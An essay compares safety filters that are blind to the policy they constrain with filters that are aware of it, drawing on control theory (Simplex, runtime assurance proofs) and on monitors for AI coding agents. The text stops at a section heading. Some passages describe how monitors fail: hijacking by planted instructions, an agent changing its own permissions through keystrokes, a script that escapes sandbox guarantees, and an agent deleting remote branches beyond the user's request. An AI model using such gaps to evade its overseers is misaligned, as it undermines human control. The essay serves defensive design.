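# Should safety filters be blind to the policy they constrain?

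## What a safety filter is and what it can know about the policy

A safety filter checks each action an automated system is about to take and allows, changes or blocks it. Control engineers have used safety filters in aircraft, cars and robots for decades, and AI developers now put them around language models that run commands on people's computers. The filter constrains the *policy*, which is the usual term in control theory and machine learning for whatever chooses the actions. The policy may be a neural network, a hand-written program or a human pilot.

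A *policy-blind* safety filter uses no information about the policy except the actions the policy proposes. A *policy-aware* filter also uses the policy's written reasoning, internal activations, weights, training or past behaviour. People disagree about which is better partly because "blind" covers several design choices that can be made separately.

### How a filter works

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a wide range of robotics methods in terms of the same three parts. A *monitor* checks whether a state or proposed action is dangerous. A *fallback* is the safe behaviour that the filter can impose instead, such as braking. An *intervention rule* determines when and how far the fallback replaces the policy's proposed action.

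Suppose a car's policy is a neural network that steers and sets the speed, with an emergency-braking filter between the network and the controls. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 25 metres here. Ten times a second, the policy proposes an action, and the monitor calculates whether full braking could still stop the car in time if that action ran for the next tenth of a second. At 28 metres from the lorry, the policy proposes holding the current speed. That would leave 26 metres, so the filter allows it. A tenth of a second later, the policy proposes the same action, but that would leave only 24 metres, so the filter brakes and the car stops one metre from the lorry.

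The monitor only had to make sure that braking would still work after each action it passed, so it never had to predict what the policy would do next. This is why it matters that the monitor looks ahead instead of only watching for collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

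The guarantee holds only in the filter's *operating domain*, the conditions under which its assumptions are true. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the filter still assumes a dry road, it brakes at 26 metres, and the car hits the lorry at about 14 metres per second.

The other running example is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's request. Its monitor is a classifier, often a second language model, that judges commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. A filter should block this command because the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have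 meant only the local copies. No formula like v²/2a can determine the danger, which depends on what the user wanted and who else relies on those branches, so the classifier makes a judgement that will sometimes be wrong.

A language-model agent's usual fallback is to refuse the command and report back, or to ask a human. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusal is not always safe, because a language model controlling a car at speed can cause a crash by declining to steer. Their filter therefore learns a fallback along with the monitor, so it can replace a blocked action with a safer one.

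A filter can fail by letting a dangerous action through (a *miss*) or by intervening on an action that would have done no harm (a *false intervention*). The right balance between the two depends on the setting. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors should reopen at the slightest doubt, because a false alarm does little harm. False interventions are much more serious in a fighter aircraft. One pilot in a study of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system thought that a single needless pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose all of its protection.

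*Coverage* is the share of a policy's dangerous actions that the filter stops, so it depends on the policy as well as the filter. For example, a classifier that catches every careless deletion but no disguised data theft has full coverage of a policy whose only dangerous actions are careless deletions, but its coverage drops to zero if the policy's only dangerous actions are disguised thefts.

### What "blind" can mean

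A filter may draw on the policy in five ways, and a designer can decide on each separately.

| What the filter may have | In the car | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The proposed action | Requested steering and speed | The command |
| (b) The policy's written reasoning | A driving model's stated reason for a lane change | The agent's notes on why the deletion is safe |
| (c) Its activations or weights | Which objects the network attends to | The output of a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations |
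| (d) A shared base model or shared training data | A monitor that learned from the same driving recordings | A reviewer made from the same language model |
| (e) Tuning on the policy's past behaviour | Records of where the network drove badly | Logs of the agent's earlier mistakes |

A filter that has only (a) is blind in the strict sense, and some filters don't use even that. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows for monitors that score only the state, like a brake that fires when the gap gets too short, whatever action the network outputs. Other filters receive more than one action at a time. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) receives a robot arm's whole planned path and slows the arm along it when a person comes near. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a paper on walking robots, calls its filter agnostic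 to the policy's internals, but the filter runs the policy forward in simulation to check where a planned series of footholds would lead. Because it uses what the policy would do in situations that have not arisen, it is policy-aware under the strict definition, even though it does not inspect the policy's internals.

Written reasoning, item (b), is not always available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors let outsiders observe, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries instead of the raw reasoning and that several Anthropic models omitted it by default. A third-party filter may therefore be blind because its developer cannot get the reasoning.

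Item (c) might be useful when a robot arm has to pick up a cup, because a filter that keeps the arm away from objects will also keep it away from the cup. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network that indicates which part of the scene the policy is attending to. It uses this to identify the intended target and remove that target from the list of obstacles.

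Unlike the other items, (d) concerns where the filter came from rather than what it receives. Making a reviewer from the policy's base model does not give it any message from the policy, but the reviewer may still reason as the policy does.

Real filters have some of these kinds of information and lack others. Anthropic accurately describes the Claude Code classifier as "reasoning-blind by design", since it does not receive the agent's explanations. But the classifier is itself a Claude model, and Anthropic tuned it with examples of how its agents had misbehaved in testing. So it lacks (b) and has (d) and (e). Information about the world, such as the state of the road or whether a code repository is public, is not information about the policy, so a blind filter can have as much of it as its designer can supply.

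A policy can also have information about its filter. A coding agent learns about its filter as it works if each refusal comes with a reason. Designers can also train the policy with the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies under the same filter that guards them in deployment, and they learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. Cao and colleagues remove the boundary between policy and filter. Their robot carries out the weighted average (1 − λ) × (the policy's action) + λ × (the safe action), with λ rising from 0 to 1 as the risk grows, and the policy learns through this blend. A filter can be blind to the policy in every respect even if the policy has trained with it for a million steps.

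### Blindness is not independence

Three other properties often travel with blindness, and people easily take one for another.

A policy and a filter are *independent* if the filter is no more likely to misjudge a case when the policy has misjudged it too. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous in one situation out of 1,000, and the filter misjudges one situation in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 situations. If their errors are *correlated*, and the filter is wrong in half of the situations where the policy is wrong, a dangerous action gets through once in 2,000 situations, which is fifty times as often. The filter's overall error rate can still be one in 100.

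*Simplicity* concerns how much there is to verify. The classic Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller to a simple backup when danger is near, and the backup is blind to the complex controller. A language-model classifier that reads only commands is also blind, but it has billions of parameters. A probe isn't blind, because it reads the policy's activations, but it can be as simple as a single weighted sum of them.

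*Isolation* concerns whether the policy can interfere with the filter's code, inputs or off switch. A coding agent works on the same machine as some of the software that restrains it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier blocks commands that send keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal pane, because an agent could use them to change its permissions. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier would not prevent this.

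Three invented cases pull these properties apart.

In the first case, a company guards its coding agent with a copy of the same model that sees only commands, so the copy is blind. Suppose the model tends to assume that any branch with a user's name in it belongs to that user alone. The agent proposes to delete such a branch, which a whole team uses, and the copy approves because its training gave it the same habit. The copy may do better than the agent on other errors, because it is instructed to look for danger and has no task to finish. Products close to this case exist. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI lets a separate agent, in place of the user, approve or deny actions that cross the boundary of the coding agent's sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer "is itself a Codex agent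 with a narrower job". A narrower job and a fresh view of the case give the reviewer some independence, but how much has to be measured and can't be inferred from the fact that it sees less.

The second case is a probe on the agent's activations, which a separate team builds using its own examples of dangerous commands. This filter is aware, since it depends entirely on the policy's internals. It is also partly independent, because it doesn't rely on the policy's choices, although it does rely on the policy's perception. If the agent registers that a branch belongs to others and deletes it anyway, the probe can detect this even when the command looks ordinary. If the agent is mistaken about whose branch it is, its activations may reflect the same mistake, and the second team can't recover the missing fact from them however well it builds the probe.

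The car also illustrates the third if its filter is replaced with a hard-wired interlock, a circuit that cuts the throttle and brakes when the measured gap is too short. The interlock has no access to the network, it is simple enough to check by hand, and no software can reach it. But it takes the gap from the same distance sensor as the network. If the sensor reads 60 metres when the lorry is 20 metres away, the network keeps driving and the interlock does not intervene. Aircraft engineers treat this as a standard hazard. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could make the F-16 system's fallback manoeuvre roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The system therefore tests its data sources and does not act when one it needs has failed.

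So a blind filter can still share the policy's errors, either because they have a common origin, as with the copy, or because they use the same inputs, as with the interlock. Blindness closes only one of the channels through which errors and influence pass from the policy to the filter.

### Two opposed arguments

The case for blindness, in numbered premises:

- **B1.** A filter earns its keep only when the policy proposes something dangerous.
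- **B2.** In those cases the policy's reasoning, activations and confidence tend to contain the same error that produced the action or, if the policy is working against the filter, to help the action past it.
- **B3.** A filter that relies on this material will therefore tend to miss the actions it exists to stop.
- **B4.** The action and the state of the world are enough to judge the danger.
- **B5.** So the filter should use those and nothing about the policy.

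A theorem supports B4. Hsu and colleagues show that, for a system with known dynamics and bounded disturbances, there is a perfect filter that overrides an action only if the action would take the system out of the set of states from which safety can still be guaranteed. Engineers can build this filter without knowing the policy or even its task. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly nine g. Without having to detect that the pilot was unconscious, the ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers also do not have to verify a blind filter again each time the policy changes, and Pandya and colleagues could put the same filter around several language-model agents without access to their weights or training data.

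The trouble is that hardly anyone can build the perfect filter. By Hsu and colleagues' account, the exact numerical method copes with no more than about six continuous variables. Everyone else uses an approximation, and that is where the opposing case begins:

- **A1.** Outside simple systems, no filter can judge danger perfectly from the action and the state.
- **A2.** In doubtful cases, a filter that knows nothing about the policy must treat good and bad policies alike. If it is strict it stops harmless actions, and if it is lenient it misses dangerous ones.
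- **A3.** The policy's reasoning, internals and record carry information about which doubtful actions are dangerous.
- **A4.** A filter gains more from this information than it loses to the errors and the manipulation that come with it.
- **A5.** So a blind filter makes more false interventions, more misses, or both, than it has to.

Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested A2 with simulated race cars in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. When the track had the grip that the filter assumed, the cars did not crash in 60 laps under either a strict or a lenient setting, but the strict setting added about a second to a 30-second lap. When the researchers reduced the grip without updating the filter, the cars crashed in 10 of 60 laps under the lenient setting and in none under the strict one. With a filter that became strict only where a low confidence score indicated that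 the policy's observations were unlike its training data, the cars never crashed on either surface and were faster than under the strict setting on both. The time saved is small, though, and the safety result depends on a coincidence. The confidence score cannot detect a slippery road, but it fell at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and those were also the places where the lost grip mattered.

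Interventions can do more harm than delaying the robot. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, a standard filter often pushed the robot into positions unlike any in its training, and the policy struggled to recover from them. A filter that instead slowed the robot along its planned path had a 51% higher task success rate in simulation. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) acknowledges a related drawback of its design. Its task-independent safety policy works with any task policy, but the two may deadlock when their objectives conflict.

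*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) supports A3 for language models, since monitors given only the final answer did much worse than monitors given the reasoning. The models were small and unusual in that they run the same layers several times, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a commercial coding agent. A blind filter may also do poorly because it lacks information about the world rather than about the policy. Anthropic's engineers hardened their classifier against synthetic attacks mainly by giving it more information about the code repository, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

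A4 is the premise that most directly contradicts the case for blindness, and the theory behind it is less favourable than it first appears. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt X and the reasoning Z with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. If Y is the property to detect, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, then the gain in accuracy δ satisfies

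0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the prompt reveals. The ideal monitor never loses by reading more. But in this model Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that already had the output would gain nothing from the reasoning either. The reasoning helps only a monitor that acts before the output exists or cannot fully judge it, which is to say an imperfect one, and imperfect monitors can also lose by reading more. Anwar and colleagues cite monitors that misleading rationalisations distracted and others that planted instructions hijacked. More information does not reliably reduce false interventions either: across six reasoning models, *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors frequently flagged harmless reasoning as a problem.

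Anwar and colleagues split a real monitor's shortfall into two parts. The *information gap* is how badly the monitor predicts what the policy will do given its reasoning, and the *elicitation error* is how badly it would judge the output even if it could predict it. A copy of the policy has no information gap. If a model ever came to reason in a private code, its own copy would therefore be the filter best able to interpret that code, but also the one most likely to share the model's mistakes. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more in current models, which are poor at hiding meaning in their reasoning. A copy has no built-in advantage in reducing that error.

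## Filters whose guarantee holds for any policy

The case for a blind filter is strongest in control engineering, where engineers can prove that some filters prevent failure whatever the policy does. The proofs need no facts about the policy, but they rely on several facts about the machine and its surroundings, most of which have no counterpart for a coding agent.

### The Simplex architecture

In *runtime assurance*, engineers check an unverified controller while it runs and keep a trusted replacement ready to take over. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to change a running plant's software without endangering the plant. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a factory's research department had found a better process that needed only a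 small software change. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify the code had halted production.

The usual safeguard was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version wins the vote even when a bug makes its output wrong. Sha and colleagues instead let different programs give different outputs and judged them by their effect on the physical system being controlled. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Audience members rewrote the controller while it was running and could insert any bugs, and the backup kept the rod balanced.

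*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the three parts of Simplex. The *advanced controller* is the unverified policy. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, verified to keep the plant within a safe region. The *decision module* combines the monitor and the intervention rule. It hands control to the baseline controller if the plant might otherwise leave the safe region before the next check. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), traditional Simplex treats the advanced controller as a black box and never gives control back to it after a switch. Many later designs do give it back.

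The same principle works for ordinary software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines engineers who have verified Bubble Sort, a slow and simple sorting program, and want to use a faster one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. They also set a deadline and check the order of the result in one pass. If the result is late or out of order, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The output is correct even if the fast program is replaced by any other program or by a person sorting by hand. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer and more complex controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle.

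Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the whole answer before anyone uses it. A steering command is not right or wrong by itself, so the filter can only check whether the car would still be recoverable afterwards. The general proof depends on that check.

### Why no policy can cause a failure

Hsu and colleagues state the proof for a wide class of filters. The *failure set* F contains every state that must never occur, such as a car overlapping a lorry. A *safe set* contains no failure states, and some control strategy can keep the system inside it forever. Small safe sets are easy to find, since a robot that never moves stays in one, but finding one large enough for useful work is much harder.

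Let Ω be the set of states from which the chosen fallback keeps the system out of F forever, under every disturbance d in an assumed range D. The function f(x, u, d) gives the next state after action u in state x. A monitor assigns a number Δ(x, u) to each state and action, and it is *valid* if

Δ(x, u) ≥ 0 ⟹ x ∉ F and f(x, u, d) ∈ Ω for every d in D.

A valid monitor never passes an action that leads to an unrecoverable state, but it may reject harmless actions.

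Now let β(x) be the fallback's action in state x, and let φ(x, u) be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes u. The *filter condition* is

Δ(x, β(x)) ≥ 0 ⟹ Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every u.

In words, if the fallback would pass the monitor's check, then so does whatever the filter actually carries out. The proof then goes step by step:

1. The system starts in a state where the fallback passes the check.
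2. The policy proposes an action. The filter condition holds for every possible proposal, so the action that the filter carries out passes the check.
3. Because the monitor is valid, the present state is not a failure, and the next state is in Ω whatever disturbance occurs.
4. In that next state the fallback passes the check again, so the argument returns to step 2 and repeats without end.

Borquez and Fisac point out that step 4 needs an assumption that Hsu and colleagues leave implicit. The fallback works from any state in Ω, but an overcautious monitor might fail to confirm this at the next state, and the filter condition would then require nothing. Borquez and Fisac therefore assume that every action that passes the check leads to a state where the fallback also passes it. A filter that applies the fallback after any failed check doesn't need this assumption, because the last action it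 passed left the system in Ω, where the fallback works whether or not the monitor can confirm it.

The guarantee extends to hostile policies because the filter condition applies "for every u". An adversary could study the filter's code and propose the worst possible action every time, and step 2 would still hold. However, the proof assumes that the policy can affect the system only through its proposals, so it does not cover a policy that can rewrite the filter.

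### The calculation for the car

Take the car and the lorry again, with 25 metres needed to stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s². Suppose its filter ignores even the proposed action and allows for the worst that any policy could do before the next check, 0.1 seconds later. If the engine can accelerate the car by at most 3 m/s², the worst case is one step at full throttle:

- The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres during the step.
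- Its speed rises to 20.3 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 20.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25.76 metres to stop.

The total is about 27.8 metres. If the gap is any smaller, the filter must brake at once, because one more step could make a crash unavoidable. For speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking deceleration b and step length Δt, the smallest gap at which the filter can wait is

vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)² / 2b.

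Every symbol in the formula describes the car or the timing of the checks. The policy's architecture, training and goals are not included, so the limit is 27.8 metres whether the policy is a neural network, a drunk driver or a saboteur. A filter that reads the proposed action can wait slightly longer. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the limit is 2 + 25 = 27 metres, so a filter that ignores the action intervenes 80 centimetres earlier than necessary.

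Suppose a hostile policy commands full throttle from 40 metres behind the lorry. The action-reading filter allows five steps, which bring the car to 21.5 m/s with 29.6 metres left. A sixth step would leave 27.5 metres, but the car would then need 29.7 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. Full braking after the fifth step would stop the car about 70 centimetres short of the lorry. The policy can command throttle again once the car is slow, but the filter applies the same check to each new command.

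Phan and colleagues apply this reasoning to a battery. Their simulated rover visits a series of targets and must never run out of power. It has no map, so its fallback is to retrace its path to the last charging station. The decision module orders it back when the charge B satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)E₄.

Here E₁ is the most energy any controller could use before the next check, with both wheels at full speed. E₂ is the energy needed to turn round, E₃ is the energy needed to drive back over the ground covered before that check, E₄ is the energy spent since leaving the station, and ε allows for errors in retracing the path. As with the car, the filter accounts for the policy only by assuming the worst case. In one run the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left.

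### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Standard methods can construct one for systems with linear dynamics and constraints, but there is no direct method for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking concrete plans at runtime instead, so that neither controller has to be verified in advance.

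At each step the policy proposes one command. The baseline controller extends it into a full plan, which for the car might be "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill and stay there". The decision module simulates the plan or, where there is uncertainty, calculates every state the system could reach. It accepts the plan only if the system would stay safe throughout and remain safe forever while repeating the last command. If it accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise it carries out the next command of the stored plan.

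Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe stored plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, even if the policy and the baseline controller are both wrong at every step. A decision module that rejected everything would also meet this standard, so they prove a second theorem: the policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

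They tested the design in two simulated settings. In the first, robots standing on a circle had to swap places with those opposite. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed, so the decision module kept the robots safe by using the previous plan. In a run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

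The second setting used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. For the baseline controller, the researchers took neural networks built to keep two aircraft apart and extended them to larger groups. They compared these networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which they set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
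|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In aviation, a separation under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, so the networks alone failed with both three and fifteen aircraft. They kept four aircraft safe but pushed them much further off course than necessary. Under Black-Box Simplex, the fifteen aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

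Runtime checks take time. For the seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision period. Longer manoeuvres would need more processors or a faster simulator. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, regard missed deadlines as the main risk of black-box designs on small onboard computers. For a wheeled robot, they did most of the calculation in advance, and the decision module then needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. Under Black-Box Simplex, a late check should reduce performance but not safety, because the system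 keeps following its stored plan. This holds only if the decision module can abandon the calculation and still issue the next command on time.

### What has to be true of the machine

The theorem's guarantee depends on its premises, which are harder to satisfy when the policy is hostile. An adversary can steer towards a rare error in the model that may never matter with an ordinary policy.

The **dynamics model** has to predict what each action does. The fifteen aircraft cleared their limit by half a foot, and the rover returned with 0.07 units of charge after a calculation that set the error allowance ε to zero. Both results are correct in simulation, where the model matches the world exactly. On real ground, a little wheel slip could have stranded the rover. Designers can add margin, which causes more false interventions, or they can watch for signs that the model has become inaccurate.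 *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor and a more robust fallback to Simplex so that it can handle some physical failures as well as software bugs.

The **disturbance bound** has to include everything that can happen without including so much that no state is safe. If the lorry might reverse at any time and keep going, it could hit the car even after the car had stopped. Braking would then be an unsafe fallback at every distance, and Ω would be empty. The designer could assume the lorry won't do this, or redefine failure as hitting something while the car is moving. Either choice makes the proof work again but narrows the guarantee.

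**Sensing** must be recent and have justified uncertainty bounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists both among a filter's basic requirements. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old is already wrong by two metres. Hsu and colleagues show how a filter can handle an unmapped area by treating everything it has not yet seen as a possible obstacle and requiring the robot to be able to stop within the space known to be free. The guarantee then depends on the software that marks space as free, so the proof does not apply if that software is a neural network that fails to detect a lorry.

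The filter needs a **fallback** that the system can physically carry out. Unlike a car, an F-16 in flight cannot stop, so Mehmood and colleagues gave their aircraft an initial plan of flying forever in clockwise circles, spaced so that they never meet.

Designers must also be able to **write down the failure set**. "No collision" is easy to define in terms of positions, but listing everything that could go wrong on a public road is much harder. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that a complete specification is impractical in such open environments because there are too many possible situations and the rare ones are unpredictable.

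Finally, the filter needs protection from the policy. Sha lists this as a condition of Simplex, along with the fallback running on time. Sha and colleagues spread control over three computers that monitor one another. They proved that this arrangement withstands malicious behaviour confined to one computer, and in their demonstration the attacker could have full administrator rights on that computer. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, from the University of Illinois, divides one processor into separate environments for normal software and secure control.

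### What remains for a coding agent

Some researchers want to apply safety filters to language models. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical dialogue in which a filter changes an AI's instructions to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To use the car filter's method to calculate the danger of an unsuitable bowl, this filter would need a model of how the person will understand the instruction, what is in their kitchen and what they will do next.

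The coding agent's branch deletion has the same problem. The dynamics premise fails because no equation predicts whether a colleague needed one of the branches, and the sensing premise fails because the filter cannot observe what the user meant. No useful disturbance bound covers everything other users and programs might do in the meantime. Refusal usually works as a fallback, but stopping halfway through a database upgrade can leave the data unusable. Above all, nobody can write down the failure set, because "deleting work that somebody still needs" does not correspond to a definite set of computer states.

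Parts of the problem do satisfy the premises. Suppose the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an environment where the operating system blocks any attempt to change files outside the project folder. Let F be the set of states in which the agent has changed an outside file. At the start it has changed none. Every write that the operating system permits stays inside the folder, and every refusal leaves the files as they were. By the same induction as for the car, no agent can reach F, however capable or hostile it is. The proof is simpler here because a file stays as it is until something changes it, whereas a car keeps moving while the filter runs, so the monitor does not need to look ahead.

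This guarantee still depends on the operating system having no exploitable flaw and checking every write. It also covers only the failure set as written. The agent could leave a script in the project folder that the user later runs outside the sandbox with full permissions. If that script deleted the user's photographs, the theorem would still hold because the agent itself changed no file outside the folder.

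Hard permission rules give the same kind of guarantee if they apply to the effects of commands. A rule that blocks any command containing certain words does not, because an agent can put the same operation in a script under another name. A server that blocks the deletion of protected branches works however the agent words the command, but it also blocks deletions the user wanted. Designers therefore have to choose between forbidding a whole class of actions and having a reviewer judge individual cases. OpenAI's coding agent combines the two by using a sandbox and an AI reviewer. The any-policy argument applies only to the sandbox, since the reviewer has just a measured success rate, which may change with the policy.

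### A certificate that survives a new policy

If its premises hold, a blind filter's safety guarantee stays valid when someone replaces the policy. This was the original purpose of Simplex, and it matters more for software that changes every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues add that safety verification gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. A company can put a new language model into an existing sandbox and keep the old proof that the agent cannot write outside the project folder. If the proof had relied on how the old model reasoned or what it tended to do, the company would need a new one.

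Hess and colleagues draw on industrial safety standards for a formula that calculates risk as the product of four factors: how often a system behaves hazardously, how likely that behaviour is to lead to a critical event, how likely the system is to fail to control the event, and how likely an uncontrolled event is to cause severe harm. Inside the operating domain, a valid filter brings the third factor to zero for the failures it covers, so a new policy that behaves hazardously ten times as often as the old one adds no risk from those failures. Outside the domain, the third factor is no longer zero, and the same change can cause ten times as many accidents. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

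The policy can also influence how much time the system spends outside the domain. A car filter that assumes dry asphalt cannot protect a car whose policy steers it onto a gravel track. Designers can prevent this by adding "leaving the approved roads" to the failure set, if the filter can detect the edge of those roads. Hess and colleagues report that safety standards require systems to detect when they are approaching or leaving their domain and to begin a controlled fallback. Borquez and Fisac doubt that systems can do this in general, because a deployed system often cannot tell when its filter's assumptions no longer hold.

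## False interventions and what knowledge of the policy saves

If a filter cannot detect when its assumptions stop holding, its designer can make them more pessimistic from the start. The designer of a car filter can assume that the road is always wet and that full braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second every second, half the dry-road figure. This protects the car in the rain, but on dry days the filter brakes much earlier than it has to. Such needless interventions have several causes besides the filter's ignorance of the policy, which is the cause cited in the case for policy-aware filters. A better blind filter would prevent some of them.

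### What makes an intervention false

At 20 m/s, the wet-road filter allows 50 metres for stopping. If it also allows for full throttle until the next check, it brakes about 53 metres from the lorry. If the road is dry and the driver was going to brake at 45 metres, the car would have stopped within 25 metres, so the filter prevented no collision. If the driver has instead fallen asleep with a foot on the accelerator, the speed, distance and proposed action are the same, but the car would hit the lorry without the filter. Only the first case is a false intervention, but a filter that receives only the state and the action cannot distinguish it from the second.

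Holding speed for a tenth of a second at 53 metres does no harm in itself. Whether harm follows depends on what the policy does next and whether the filter stays in place. A filter with the information that the road was dry could let both drivers continue to about 28 metres and then stop only the sleeping one.

A monitor can therefore test whether some policy could stay safe from the current state, or whether the policy in use will. At 53 metres on a dry road, some policy could stay safe, but only the alert driver will. The monitor in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* uses the first test. It values each state by the best outcome that any sequence of actions could achieve, so it counts a car one kilometre from the kerb as safe even if the car's policy is driving straight at the kerb.

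Similarly, a coding agent that stops a database server does little harm if its next command restarts the server, but it causes an outage if it moves on to another task.

### An exact filter gains nothing from knowing the policy

Blindness is to blame only for the false interventions that knowledge of the policy would have avoided. An exact filter has none of these. This is the perfect filter described earlier, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines by the maximal safe set Ω*, the states from which some strategy can avoid failure under every disturbance in the assumed range D. The argument has four steps:

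1. The exact filter overrides an action only if some disturbance in D would then carry the system outside Ω*.
2. Outside Ω*, every strategy fails against some sequence of disturbances in D. If one strategy always succeeded, the state would belong to Ω*.
3. Whatever the policy plans to do next is one of those strategies.
4. So a filter that let the action through because it knew the plan would lose its guarantee against D.

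Suppose D includes both wet and dry roads, and the driver proposes to hold speed when the car is 51 metres from the lorry. That would leave 49 metres, and stopping on a wet road requires 50, so the exact filter brakes. Knowing that the driver intends to brake at 45 metres would not help, because on a wet road the car would then hit the lorry at about 6 m/s. If the road is dry, the intervention is false, but it happened because the filter lacked a measurement of the road's grip, which is information about the world. The driver's plan could be indirect evidence of grip, since a driver who has felt the tyres hold may brake later. But a filter that relies on this evidence trusts the driver's perception instead of assuming the worst case.

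The argument also works for guarantees that allow a small chance of failure. If no strategy can achieve a 99% chance of staying safe after an action, the policy's own plan can't either. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) sets a related standard for an approximate filter that tests many randomly drawn control sequences. The filter should override the policy only when a safe sequence is unlikely to exist.

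Hsu and colleagues prove that the best policy behind a perfect filter performs the task as well as the best policy that satisfies the safety requirement unaided. This result covers only the best policy, and a policy that keeps choosing actions that would leave the safe set can still do badly. Hsu and colleagues note that the filter then switches rapidly on and off near the boundary, which makes the motion erratic. Designers avoid this by making the filter intervene earlier and more gently, but it then corrects some harmless actions.

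### Bounds, approximations and crude fallbacks

Real filters are not exact, and a designer has to know why a filter intervenes too often before deciding what information would help.

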